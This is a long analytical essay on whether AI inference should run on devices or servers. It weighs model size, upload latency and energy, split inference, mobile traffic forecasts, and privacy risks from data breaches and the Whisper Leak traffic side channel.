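| Phone, older version | statistical, 8.1 million parameters | small | 20.7% |
| Phone, new version | deep network, 2.7 million parameters | small | 15.2% |
| Server-sized network | deep network, 49.3 million parameters | small | 12.3% |
| Server, older version | statistical | full | 13.5% |
| Server, new version | deep network, 49.3 million parameters | full | 9.9% |

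Size accounts well for the gap between 15.2% and 9.9%. Lei and colleagues attribute about half of it to the smaller network and the rest to the smaller language model. The server's network took up only 51 megabytes, so it would have fitted in the memory of their test phone, a Nexus 4 with 2 gigabytes. But it had about 18 times as many parameters as the phone's network, so it needed about 18 times as much arithmetic for each slice of sound. The small system already took 0.79 seconds on average to process a second of speech, even though it ran the network on only every other slice. For the slowest tenth of recordings it took 1.24 seconds or more, so the phone fell behind the speaker.

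Neural networks did not move speech recognition to servers, though, and they even made it easier to do on the phone. A network with 1.5 million parameters already made fewer errors than the older acoustic model and took up 17% of the space. Deep learning cut errors by just over a quarter on both the phone and the server, so the phone still made about one and a half times as many errors as the server.

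A broader version of the argument about size still holds. Better speech recognition took more computing than a phone had, whether the method was statistical or neural, so a company that wanted the fewest errors would have used servers in either case. The phone's new system came close to the server's older one, with error rates of 15.2% and 13.5%, but by then the server had improved too. A company that compares its phone system with the best one available can find the phone system inadequate for years, even as it improves.

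The older phone model also supports the data explanation. Lei and colleagues trained it on 4.2 million anonymised recordings, more than 3,000 hours, drawn at random from people's voice searches and dictation. Their language model learned from about 20 billion words, including search queries and transcripts of users' speech. Google had the recordings because its recogniser ran on servers, so even the system that could work without a connection depended on years of uploads.

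That shows that the uploads were valuable to Google, but not that Google kept recognition on its servers to get them. Lei and colleagues were trying to move the work off the servers. Voice search would have needed a connection even with recognition on the phone, because the web index is in the data centre, although the phone could have sent a line of text instead of a recording. Dictating a text message doesn't need Google's servers once the phone can recognise the words, so dictation is the better test of the company's motives.

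### Face detection

Apple detected faces on its devices before it used deep learning, with a method based on the Viola-Jones detector. It began work on a neural network for the task in 2014 and released one in iOS 10 in 2016. Apple's 2017 account of the work supports the argument about size quite strongly. Deep networks needed orders of magnitude more memory and much more computing than the older methods, and a typical high-end phone was "not a viable platform" for them. According to Apple, most of the industry got around the problem by sending images to servers.

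Apple says it could not do the same because of its commitment to privacy. It says devices encrypted photographs before uploading them to iCloud, and only the user's own devices could decrypt them. This probably overstates how much encryption limited Apple. End-to-end encryption, which keeps even Apple from reading the photographs, was not available for iCloud photographs until December 2022, and then only as an optional setting. Apple also designed the encryption itself, so keeping the work on the phone was a product decision.

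The networks that were accurate enough had more than 20 layers and did not fit in a phone's memory, so Apple's engineers used "teacher-student" training. They trained a large network, the teacher, to find faces, then trained a much simpler one, the student, to reproduce the teacher's outputs as closely as possible. The student therefore did not have to learn the task from labelled examples alone.

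The network covers an image with a grid of overlapping tiles. For each tile it estimates whether there is a face and, if so, where its edges are. To find faces of different sizes, the phone runs the network on five copies of the image at different scales. The five runs share one set of parameters, which saves memory. Apple also split the graphics chip's work into pieces that each take less than a millisecond, so that the screen would keep responding while the phone searched the user's photo library.

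Apple does not say how much accuracy the student network lost, only that it was accurate enough for the intended uses. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether companies that used servers got better face detection by doing so or had just not tried to shrink their networks.

Deep networks for vision began on servers because of their size. Apple's business explains why it ran them on the same generation of phones instead. It sells phones, can advertise privacy as a reason to buy them, and had no cloud service for image analysis to protect. A company that sold image analysis to other developers would have had no product if the analysis had run on the phones of those developers' customers.

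The explanation from Facebook's engineers fits Apple just as well. Apple designs its own processors and operating system, and had about a dozen chips to support, while Facebook had two thousand. Apple's 2017 account describes tuning the student network closely to the company's own software for running neural networks. A company with Apple's commitment to privacy but Facebook's range of phones would have found the same project much harder. Apple differs from most other companies in both its commitment to privacy and the hardware it has to support, so comparing it with them cannot show which mattered more.

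### The Echo speakers

Amazon moved some speech processing for its Echo smart speakers the other way, from the device to the server. Owners of some models could choose a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker process their speech itself, until Amazon ended the option on 28 March 2025. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports Amazon's explanation that it was adding generative AI features to its assistant Alexa that relied on the processing power of its cloud, and that less than 0.03% of customers used the setting.

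The 0.03% figure is weak evidence of how many people wanted local processing. Only three models offered the setting (the Echo Show 10, the Echo Show 15 and one version of the Echo Dot), and the customer had to live in the United States and use the device in English. If Amazon divided by all its customers, the percentage would have been small even if the setting was popular among those who could use it. The figure does show that Amazon was maintaining separate software for very few people.

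Model size explains part of the change, since a request that needs a large language model has to go to a data centre. But the speaker could already process speech by itself, and a language model can work from a transcript, so size alone does not explain why Amazon had to receive the recording as well as the words. A model that takes in sound directly, and so can use tone of voice, would need the recording, but Amazon's statement mentions only processing power.

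The desire for training data does not easily explain this case either. Amazon switched customers who had used the old setting to "Don't save recordings", which limits what the company can learn from their speech. This would have been an odd default if Amazon had ended local processing to obtain training data. Recordings from a few customers in every ten thousand would also have added little to what Amazon already received from the rest.

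Wu and colleagues' point about maintenance explains the most. Amazon would have had to maintain a second way of handling speech, for three devices and one language, while it rebuilt the assistant around a large model. It said it preferred to concentrate on the privacy controls that customers used most. Avoiding maintenance is a business reason, but a different one from wanting the recordings. Either way, users' recordings now leave the house.

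### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be a company that kept using servers for years after its on-device version had become as accurate. None of the three cases provides this evidence. Google's phone system made 50% more errors than its server system, and neither Apple nor Amazon published accuracy figures for both versions. Researchers could measure this themselves by running the same recordings or photographs through a company's app with the network connection on and off, and repeating the test each year.

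The data a device sends, and how long the company keeps it, are also evidence of why the company uses servers. Processing recordings on a server doesn't require keeping them for months, so a company that does must have another reason. If a phone can produce a good transcript but the app uploads the sound anyway, the company either has a model that works better from sound or has another use for the recordings.

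Comparisons within one company avoid the difficulty with Apple, because the source of revenue stays the same. The best example among these cases is Facebook, which had the same interest in data whether people used Android phones, iPhones or Oculus headsets, yet made fuller use of the device's own hardware where that hardware was more uniform. This favours the engineers' explanation, although a headset has to respond so quickly that Facebook had no realistic alternative to processing on the device.

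The data explanation is stronger for training than for inference. Google trained its recogniser on its users' speech, and the habit of recording customers was older than deep learning, as Whittaker says.

Internal planning documents would be the most direct evidence of motive. Google's 2013 projection about voice search is close to one, and it concerns the cost of the computing. Similar evidence for the data explanation would show a company weighing the value of the recordings when it decided where to run the recogniser. Lei and colleagues, Apple and Amazon describe no such calculation, though a company that had made one would have little reason to publish it.

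## What it costs to send data instead of computing on the device

According to the surveys, uploading takes time, drains the battery and uses network capacity. The amounts depend almost entirely on what the phone is sending. The operator of a data centre pays separately for traffic between the chips inside it.

Delay matters for inference because someone is usually waiting for the answer. A phone can send training data later, while it is charging on Wi-Fi, so only the amount of data matters. The same is true of federated learning, in which devices keep their raw data and send changes to the model instead.

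### When uploading is faster

Let D be the size of the data, B the upload bandwidth, S the time the server needs to compute the answer, and L the time the device would need to compute it locally. Uploading is faster when

D / B + S < L

The rule leaves out the time to return the answer, which is tiny if the answer is a label or a line of text.

Kang, Hauswald and colleagues (2017), in *Neurosurgeon*, measured each of these quantities for AlexNet, the image network from 2012. Their device was an Nvidia development board with the same chip as the Nexus 9 tablet, and their server had one of Nvidia's data-centre graphics cards. The input was a 152-kilobyte image. These are the times in milliseconds:

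| Where AlexNet ran | Upload | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server, over 3G | 870 | 6 | 876 |
| Server, over LTE (4G) | 180 | 6 | 186 |
| Server, over Wi-Fi | 95 | 6 | 101 |
| Device, main processor | 0 | 382 | 382 |
| Device, graphics chip | 0 | 81 | 81 |

The server computed more than 13 times as fast as the device's graphics chip, but the upload took over 94% of the total time on every connection, so a faster server would have made almost no difference.

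Rearranging the rule gives the break-even bandwidth, D / (L − S). The image (D) is about 1.2 million bits, and the server saves 75 milliseconds of computing compared with the graphics chip (L − S), so uploading is faster only above about 16 megabits per second. The Wi-Fi connection in the test carried about 13, LTE about 7 and 3G about 1.4, so the graphics chip was faster than the server on all three, by 20 milliseconds on Wi-Fi. Kang and colleagues write that the server performs better over fast Wi-Fi, which is true of the energy the device used but not of the times they report.

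The device's main processor was much slower, so the break-even bandwidth fell to about 3 megabits per second, and the server was faster over both LTE and Wi-Fi. Facebook's engineers found that most phones of the period had weak graphics chips, so for a typical phone on LTE, sending the photograph to a server was faster.

The rule must also include the time a signal takes to travel to the data centre and back, which more bandwidth does not shorten. Adding Belcastro and colleagues' 20-millisecond delay to the server's time raises the break-even bandwidth for the graphics chip from 16 to 22 megabits per second. With a delay of 75 milliseconds or more, the server would be slower than the chip at any bandwidth.

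Servers also slow down when many people use them. As Kang and colleagues increased the load on their server, the time to get a result for one image sent over Wi-Fi rose from 105 to 753 milliseconds, about twice as long as the device's main processor would have needed on its own.

Phones have since become fast enough to run a network of AlexNet's size in less time than it takes to send the data to a data centre. Even at 1% of its rated speed, the AI processor in the iPhone 16 Pro would finish AlexNet's 0.7 billion operations in two milliseconds, a tenth of the delay in reaching the data centre. But upload time is an argument against the cloud only for models that the device could run itself, because a model that doesn't fit on the device has to run elsewhere, however slow the upload.

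### Battery use

Zhu, Wei and Brooks (2018), in *Cloud No Longer a Silver Bullet, Edge to the Rescue*, argued that sending data also wastes energy. They put the energy needed to send one bit over Wi-Fi or a mobile network at around a microjoule, a million times the picojoule or so needed for one arithmetic operation. By these figures, uploading the test image would take about 1.2 joules, and running AlexNet on it would take less than a thousandth of a joule.

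Kang and colleagues measured the energy their device used and found a much smaller difference between computing and sending. The graphics chip used less energy to process the image than the device needed to send it over LTE or 3G, but more than it needed to send it over Wi-Fi. Zhu and colleagues' figure for computing counts only the arithmetic, and leaves out the memory reads, which use most of the energy, and the power that the rest of the device draws during the computation.

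For a language model, uploading the prompt uses less of the phone's battery than generating the answer on the phone. A 200-word prompt is about 1.2 kilobytes, or 10,000 bits, so sending it would take about a hundredth of a joule at Zhu and colleagues' rate, plus the energy to wake the phone's radio. Generating a 500-token answer on the phone could take 280 joules for memory reads alone, at the 2015 energy figures. The server also uses electricity to generate the answer.

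Uploading video uses much more power. A phone that uploads 3 megabits per second for an hour sends 10.8 billion bits. At a microjoule per bit, that takes 10,800 joules, a fifth of the energy in a 15-watt-hour battery.

### Splitting a network between the device and the server

Each layer of a neural network passes its results to the next, so the device can run the first few layers and upload their results instead of the original image. This is called split inference. It saves time if those results are smaller than the image, or if the remaining layers are the ones the device runs slowly.

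AlexNet's early layers apply many small filters to the image and produce more data than they receive. Pooling layers then shrink the data by up to 4.7 times, because they keep only the largest value from each small region. The last layers connect every input to every output and take much longer to compute, and the first of these accounts for 45% of the device's computing time. Over Wi-Fi, Kang and colleagues got the best result by running the layers before that one on the device and the rest in the data centre. This was twice as fast as uploading the image and used 18% less of the device's energy.

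Their program, Neurosurgeon, automatically finds the best place to split a network. It predicts how long each layer would take on the device and on the server, checks the current bandwidth and how busy the server is, and adds up the time for every possible split. Kang and colleagues tested it on eight networks for images, speech and text, over three kinds of connection, with and without the device's graphics chip. On average, it was 3.1 times as fast as always uploading the input and used 59.5% less energy on the device. It also let the same servers handle 1.5 times as many requests.

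Most of this gain came from choosing the right machine for each request, and very little came from splitting the network. To get the fastest result, the program split the network in the middle in only one of the 48 combinations of network, connection and processor. In the other 47 it ran the entire network in one place. Three of the networks label the words in a sentence, and they always ran on the device, where each layer took less than half a millisecond. The speech network always ran on the server, because its layers were slow on the device and the data stayed about the same size until the last layer.

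Neurosurgeon needs the complete network on both the device and the server so that it can change where it splits the computation when the connection gets worse. It therefore cannot help with a model that is too large for the device.

### Splitting a language model

Language models are harder to split between device and server because they write an answer one token at a time, and each token can require another exchange with the server. In *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a split system on a model of about 7 billion parameters. The device converts the prompt into lists of numbers, and the server runs them through the model's layers. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it would continue the text. The server and the device each compute part of every score, and the device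 adds the parts and picks the next token.

The vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, so at one byte per score the server sends about 150 kilobytes for each token of the answer. Li and colleagues reduce this to about 48 kilobytes for English by sending scores only for the 30% of tokens that English needs. They also reduce the number of exchanges by having a small module on the device predict the next few tokens, which the server checks all at once. When the module predicted five tokens at a time, the server accepted 85% of them.

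On a connection with 100 megabits per second and a 20-millisecond round trip, a system that ran only part of its model on a device with a consumer graphics card took 96 milliseconds per token, 46% less than a simpler way of splitting the model. A smaller model that ran entirely on the same device took 92 milliseconds but scored 46.1 on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 54.3 for the split system.

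Li and colleagues also report that the split system was more than twice as fast as running the model entirely on the server, which took 239 milliseconds per token. But 239 milliseconds is very slow for a data-centre chip. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 14 gigabytes, which an Nvidia H200 could read about 340 times per second. A well-run server would generate the answer faster than either system and send only text to the device.

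Splitting the model also increases traffic. At 48 kilobytes per token, a 500-token answer requires 24 megabytes, compared with about 2 kilobytes for the text itself. The main reason to accept this is privacy, because the server does not receive the prompt as text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers it receives can still reveal something about the prompt.

### Text, speech, photographs and video

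The break-even rule gives very different results for different kinds of data. The sizes in this table are rough assumptions, and the three speeds stand for a poor connection, an ordinary one and a fast one:

| Data | Size | 1 megabit per second | 10 megabits per second | 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 200 words | 1.2 kilobytes | 0.01 s | 0.001 s | 0.0001 s |
| Document of 128,000 tokens | 0.5 megabytes | 4 s | 0.4 s | 0.04 s |
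| One minute of compressed speech | 180 kilobytes | 1.4 s | 0.14 s | 0.014 s |
| Photograph shrunk for a model | 152 kilobytes | 1.2 s | 0.12 s | 0.012 s |
| Photograph as taken | 3 megabytes | 24 s | 2.4 s | 0.24 s |
| One minute of high-definition video | 22.5 megabytes | 180 s | 18 s | 1.8 s |

Uploading a text prompt takes negligible time. A phone that generates 17 tokens per second takes about 29 seconds to write a 500-token answer. A server that gives each user 44 tokens per second takes about 11 seconds, even with a model ten times as large. The server saves 18 seconds, and uploading a 200-word prompt would take that long only at about 500 bits per second, less than a thousandth of the slowest speed in the table.

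Even a very long document is faster to upload than to process on a phone. Uploading 128,000 tokens takes four seconds on a poor connection, while a OnePlus 15 would need almost a minute and a half to process them at the 1,464 tokens per second it reached with a small model.

Speech also needs little bandwidth. The phone can upload the recording while the person is still talking, so the connection only has to carry compressed speech as it is spoken. That takes about 24 kilobits per second, a small fraction of the capacity of even the poor connection. Google's 2013 phone recogniser was less accurate than the server's and only just kept up with the speaker, so the server was the better choice whenever the connection worked.

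Many image networks work on a small version of the picture, so a phone can often shrink a 3-megabyte photograph to a few hundred kilobytes before sending it. Uploading the full-size original just for recognition wastes most of the data, unless the network needs the detail. But if the user is backing up or posting the photograph anyway, recognising what is in it on the server adds no upload.

Live video arrives continuously, so a connection that is too slow keeps falling further behind. Ericsson's *The rise of uplink demand in AI-driven mobile networks* (2026) gives rates of 1 to 3 megabits per second in each direction for a high-definition video call, several megabits per second per camera for a drone, and 1 to 10 megabits per second for smart glasses. At 3 megabits per second, one hour of video is 1.35 gigabytes.

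Delay rules out the cloud for some of these uses even where bandwidth is ample. A headset that tracks its wearer's hands 60 times a second has less than 17 milliseconds for each image, less than a round trip to a distant data centre takes. Ericsson similarly expects self-driving cars to keep safety-critical functions inside the vehicle, while sending a few megabits per second of data about their condition and surroundings. They would send live video only when they need help from a person, for less than 1% of the time they operate.

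A device can also do part of the video processing itself and send only the relevant footage. If a small detector on a security camera picks out the 1% of footage in which someone appears, the average upload drops from 3 megabits per second to 30 kilobits per second, about the same as speech. The detector doesn't have to be very accurate, because the server can discard false alarms, but the server cannot recover footage the detector missed.

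### How much mobile traffic AI produces

Uploads to AI services should show up in network traffic if they are a heavy burden. Ericsson (2026), which makes mobile network equipment, found that generative AI's share of mobile data on one operator's network grew from 0.06% to 0.31% in 18 months, but warns that other operators may not see the same growth. According to IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* (2026), the measurement covered 29 AI apps during one week in late September and early October 2026, and ChatGPT accounted for about 70% of the AI traffic.

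Uploads make up about 30% of AI apps' traffic, compared with about 10% of mobile traffic as a whole. If those shares hold for this operator, AI apps produced a little under 1% of its uploads. Most mobile traffic is still video, which Ericsson expects to make up almost 80% of the total in 2026.

The measurement probably misses some AI traffic. It leaves out anything people send over their home Wi-Fi, and the 29 AI apps would not include an AI feature inside another app, such as a photo service that recognises faces on its servers. But even several times the measured share would be small, and *The growth rate in mobile traffic has picked up* (Wood, 2026) concludes that AI is not behind the recent acceleration in mobile traffic.

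Forecasts predict a larger effect than measurements have found. Ericsson modelled upload traffic in a typical city and found that between 2025 and 2031 it would roughly double with light AI use, triple with moderate use and grow fivefold with heavy use. The middle scenario assumes that 43% of subscribers use an AI assistant on their phone for 10 minutes a day and 7% use one on smart glasses for 28 minutes. It also assumes that AI applications upload 1.5 megabits per second on average, or about 112 megabytes in 10 minutes. Fifty typed questions and answers would come to about 1 megabyte, even with 20 kilobytes for each exchange to allow for encryption and formatting. The forecast therefore depends on people showing their assistants live video, and is of little use for estimating traffic from typed requests.

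Ericsson sells operators the equipment to handle the growth it predicts, and its past traffic forecasts have been decent but slightly high. IEEE Techblog reports that mobile data traffic in 2025 was 9% below Ericsson's 2019 forecast. Ericsson attributes the shortfall partly to augmented-reality devices that did not reach the market or sold less than expected. The new scenarios depend partly on smart glasses, which could also fall short of expectations.

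Warnings that networks would run out of capacity have also been wrong so far. Zhu and colleagues cited a projection that mobile traffic would pass 30 exabytes (billion gigabytes) a month by 2020, and said this would greatly exceed what wireless networks could carry. In 2025 mobile networks carried 146 exabytes a month. But capacity is still short in some places. Mobile operators designed their networks mainly for downloads, and Ericsson says that people at the edge of a tower's coverage get very low upload speeds. Uploads were growing faster than downloads in 43 of the 55 operators' networks it studied in 2025.

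### Expensive data and failed connections

A user pays for uploads even when the network has spare capacity. Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that in some emerging markets the cost of data could amount to half of a family's income. That figure is old and prices vary widely between countries, but the relative cost of different kinds of data does not depend on the price. If a gigabyte costs five dollars, fifty typed exchanges a day cost about 15 cents a month, while one hour of high-definition video costs $6.75.

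Ericsson expects the average smartphone to use 25 gigabytes a month by the end of 2026. Typed exchanges at the same rate would use about 0.1% of that, and 18.5 hours of continuous video would use all of it. Smart glasses that streamed everything the wearer saw to a server would exceed that monthly average within two days.

Running a model on the phone also uses data, because the phone has to download the model first. A model with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits each is 3.5 gigabytes, as much data as nearly ten years of those typed exchanges, and every new version means another download. For text, a person with an expensive data plan would spend less by using a server, unless they could download the model over free Wi-Fi. Sending video to a server would use as much data as the download in under three hours.

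Spending more money doesn't help when there is no connection. Chen and colleagues point to rural areas and disaster zones, where people may have little or no coverage, and to commuter trains, stadiums and campuses, where too many people use the same network at once. In these places, a small prompt can take seconds to get through, compared with a hundredth of a second on a poor but steady connection. An app that must keep working there needs a complete model on the device, even if it normally sends requests to a better one on a server.

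## Whether central storage makes data less secure

Sending a prompt to a data centre uses almost none of a phone's time or battery, but it puts a copy of the prompt on somebody else's computer. Sattler and colleagues call the central store a single point of failure and think it makes users' data less safe. An intruder in a company's database may get everyone's data, whereas someone who steals a phone gets only one person's. Their evidence is a link to Wikipedia's long list of data breaches.

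*Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) starts from the opposite premise, that conventional cybersecurity can protect a data centre's network and the new difficulties arise when neural networks move onto devices. A data centre's operator can lock the building, employ people to watch for intruders and update every server within hours. A phone goes wherever its owner goes and may run software that is years out of date.

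Both arguments are about outsiders, not about what the operator itself does with the data.

### Four exposures of AI users' data

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to a bug in open-source software. The servers kept users' information in a fast temporary store, and requests to that store shared a pool of connections. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request could pick it up. This usually caused an error, but occasionally the leftover reply was of the type the next request expected, so one user received another's data. That morning OpenAI had made a change that caused far more cancellations than usual.

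Some users may also have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. The bug may have revealed the names, addresses and last four digits of the card numbers of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug and added a check that the data belong to the user who asked for them. It believes that very few people's details reached someone else.

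Italy's regulator fined OpenAI 15 million euros in a case covering a data breach and the company's use of personal data for training. Gupta (2024), in *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*, says the breach affected about 440 Italian users and went unreported. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 because Italy had no jurisdiction over the company, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

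This kind of fault can happen only on a shared server, because a phone that runs its own model has no other users whose data it could return by mistake.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made a simpler error by leaving a database open to the internet without a password. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security firm, found it in January 2025 within minutes of starting to check which of DeepSeek's systems were publicly reachable. It held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, including chat histories in plain text and secret keys to DeepSeek's services. Anyone who found the database could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported the problem. The log entries could have come from far fewer than a million users, and Wiz deliberately looked at little more than the list of tables.

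The largest exposure of chats to come to light in 2026 involved Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes its users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The app also kept a copy of every conversation on Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that the app's developer, Codeway, had misconfigured Firebase, so almost anyone could register as a valid user and read the stored files. An independent researcher found 300 million messages from more than 25 million people there, including questions about suicide and illegal drugs. Codeway said it fixed the fault within hours of hearing about it, according to Digital Watch's *Security flaw reveals AI chat histories at scale*.

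The OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026), a machine-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor, gives a different count for the same app, 406 million records from more than 18 million users. It attributes the count to the security firm CovertLabs, which found that 196 of the 198 iPhone apps it examined, most of them AI apps, leaked users' data.

In these three cases, the company or a well-meaning researcher discovered the problem, but in October 2026 criminals found one first. The software company Notion paid a supplier, Fireworks AI, to run some of its models and to sort customers' AI chats for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that on 23 October intruders attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development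 machines. The next day they went through the provider to reach those machines and got access to billing records and customers' datasets. It was Fireworks' second breach that month.

The datasets included transcripts of Notion AI chats. Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep no data, but Notion learned during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some, according to KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026). Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that the theft affected fewer than 1% of workspaces, and that for most of these the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. A transcript's content can still identify its author. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks on 3 November, deleted its data there the next day, and wrote to the affected customers on 9 November, 16 days after the intruders got in. It advised them to change any passwords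 they had pasted into a chat.

Three of the four cases came from mistakes in software or its settings, and in the fourth the intruders came in through a supplier's supplier. None involved an attack on a large data centre's defences, and better locks and guards would not have helped. Professionals may protect data well at the companies that run the biggest data centres, but users' data also reach app makers and contractors with far fewer security staff.

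Chat & Ask AI's users may have felt safe because they were talking to models from well-known companies, but the app connecting them to those models lost their messages, not the companies. Such intermediaries are common, and Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) describes another exposure, at the AI platform 302.ai. Researchers found 17.6 million files in open storage there, including more than 144,000 chat logs, but confirmed no malicious access.

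### What encrypted traffic reveals

An eavesdropper can learn something about a conversation with a chatbot without breaking into any computer. Chatbots encrypt their traffic, which hides the words, but the usual encryption leaves each packet about as long as the text inside it. Most services send the answer a few words at a time, as the model writes it, so anyone watching the connection, such as an internet provider, a government or another person on the same café Wi-Fi, can see the size of each packet and the time between packets.

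In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this pattern reveals the topic. They put 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal to 28 language models, along with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and recorded the encrypted replies. They trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart using only packet sizes and timing. On a standard score for finding rare cases, where 100% is perfect, the classifiers scored above 98% for 17 of the 28 models. They scored 82 to 84% for Google's models and 71 to 78% for Amazon's, possibly because these companies send more words in each packet.

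McDonald and Bar Or also estimate that, for 17 models, if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the topic, an observer could pick out 5 to 20% of those conversations without any false alarms. The experiment used fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions, which is too few to show that there would be no false alarms, because it could not reliably detect a rate of one in 50,000. At that rate, half of the conversations the observer flagged would be about something else, even if the observer caught 20% of the real ones. That might still be accurate enough for a government looking for people to investigate.

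The researchers tried adding random filler to each packet, sending several words together, and inserting fake packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic* reports that fake packets can triple the traffic, which is a minor burden for typed text. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have introduced countermeasures. Other providers declined to act or did not reply.

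Sharing a server also creates leaks between its users. To save computing, an operator may store a model's work on one prompt and reuse it for a similar one, which makes the answer faster. McDonald and Bar Or report that Zheng and colleagues showed how an attacker on the same server can guess at other people's prompts and learn from the response times what they have asked.

An operator can close this second leak by not reusing work between users. The pattern of packet sizes and timing comes from sending answers over a network, so it would remain even if the operator stored nothing. A phone that runs its own model avoids both leaks because it doesn't send answers over a network or share work with other users.

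An eavesdropper may learn more than the topic. In another earlier study that McDonald and Bar Or describe, Weiss and colleagues worked out the length of each token from the packet sizes, then used a language model to reconstruct plausible sentences of the answer from those lengths. But an eavesdropper has to be in the right place on the network and gets only a topic or a guess at the wording, whereas a stranger can read the full text of millions of conversations in an open database.

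### Risks on the user's side

Keeping data on a device exposes it to theft, malware and the owner's mistakes. Current phones encrypt their storage and tie the key to the owner's passcode, so someone who steals a locked phone usually can't read what is stored on it. A thief who takes the phone unlocked, or has watched the owner type the passcode, may get years of messages and pictures. Laptop protection varies more, because not every owner turns encryption on.

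Malware can copy saved passwords from a device that never leaves the house. AI in Arabia's *ChatGPT hit by data breach* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 ChatGPT logins turned up in 2024 on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen data. Such collections commonly come from customers' infected computers, with no break-in at the company. The figure is small compared with ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, but it includes only logins that were offered for sale and counted.

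Storing conversations on a server can also add a new risk to those on the user's phone. Anyone with a stolen login can sign in from another country and read the conversations without touching the phone. If the phone ran the model and stored the conversations only locally, the login would be useless, though malware on the phone might still read the files.

People who run models on their own servers can make the same error as DeepSeek. OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) summarises research by the firm Legit Security, which found hundreds of open-source model servers, and databases that feed documents to models, leaking emails, financial records and secret keys. Most owners have since secured them. These companies ran AI themselves and neglected to protect it, which supports the view that professionals do better. The research tells us less about phones, because a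 model that serves only the phone it runs on does not accept connections from the internet.

Putting a model on a device also lets attackers study the model. Isakov and colleagues describe how somebody who has the device can record the parameters as they travel from the memory chip to the processor. The model belongs to the developer, so this does not directly harm the phone's owner, but it can hurt users in other ways. A model may have memorised parts of its training data, and the survey gives the example of predictive keyboards that memorised PIN codes and passwords. An attacker who has the parameters can also more easily find inputs that fool the model, such as an image that a security camera will misread.

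Some attacks target the user's data directly. Researchers have reconstructed an input image by measuring how much power a chip drew while it processed the first layer of an image network. This requires access to the device and some skill, and the most invasive methods, such as opening the chip and probing its circuits, need a specialised laboratory and may destroy the device. A criminal who wants a stranger's photographs has cheaper ways to get them. Isakov and colleagues add that timing attacks may work less well on devices than in the cloud, because they usually target machines that many people share, and a device typically serves one person.

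### Why breach counts cannot settle the matter

Lists of data breaches cover breaches at organisations. By late November 2026, Rees's *Data Breach Tracker* had recorded 267 confirmed incidents since January 2025, counting only those that affected the public or national security. It would not include a family whose laptop picked up password-stealing malware. Companies often have a legal duty to report a breach, but people don't have to report a stolen phone to a data protection authority, and many victims of malware never notice it. The police may record the theft of a phone, but not whether the thief read anything on it.

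Researchers also find central exposures more easily because they can scan the internet for open databases, as Wiz did, but not people's phones. More searching produces more reports, even if operators are becoming more careful.

The numbers in the reports are also hard to compare. A "record" was a log line for DeepSeek, a message for Chat & Ask AI and a file for 302.ai, where fewer than 1% of the files were chat logs. The two counts of users for a single app differ by 7 million. Dividing 300 million messages by 25 million users gives an average of 12 leaked messages per person for Chat & Ask AI, while a single unlocked phone may expose tens of thousands of one person's photographs and messages.

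Most of the figures also measure how much data someone could have read, which may be more than anyone did read. No one has confirmed that a criminal read any chats in the DeepSeek database. Notion lost less data, but it went to people who break into companies for money.

### A fairer measure

A better comparison is the number of records that an average user can expect to have exposed in a year. For data that an operator holds, this is

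p × f × r

where p is the number of exposures the operator suffers per year, f is the share of its users that each one affects, and r is the number of records exposed per affected user. For data on a device, it is

q × d

where q is the chance that an intruder gets into the device in a given year, and d is the number of records the intruder finds there.

Neither formula includes the number of users. If a company with 25 million customers loses everyone's data once every ten years, and a thief gets into one in ten of 25 million phones each year, both arrangements produce 25 million exposures over ten years. The company's breach would be news around the world and the phone break-ins would hardly be noticed, but the average person's risk would be the same. The term "single point of failure" describes how losses cluster, but gives little information about how large each person's risk is.

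The size of a data store can still affect the risk indirectly. A store with 25 million people's data attracts better attackers than any one phone does. But a company that spends a dollar a year per customer on security has 25 million dollars a year to hire staff, which a phone's owner cannot do with a dollar.

Nobody has published a good estimate of q for phones, but we can use the formulas to work out how rare an operator's breaches would have to be. Suppose an intruder gets into one phone in 100 each year, and the operator and the phone hold the same records. An operator that exposes half its users at a time, roughly what happened to Chat & Ask AI if its claim of 50 million users is right, is as safe as the phone only if this happens at most once in 50 years. An operator that exposes 1% of its users at a time, the upper limit in Notion's case, could have one incident every year and still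 be as safe. If phones are ten times safer than this, both operators would have to be ten times safer too. CovertLabs found leaks in 196 of 198 apps, so it is hard to believe that small app makers could keep to one breach in 50 years, though it is possible for the largest companies.

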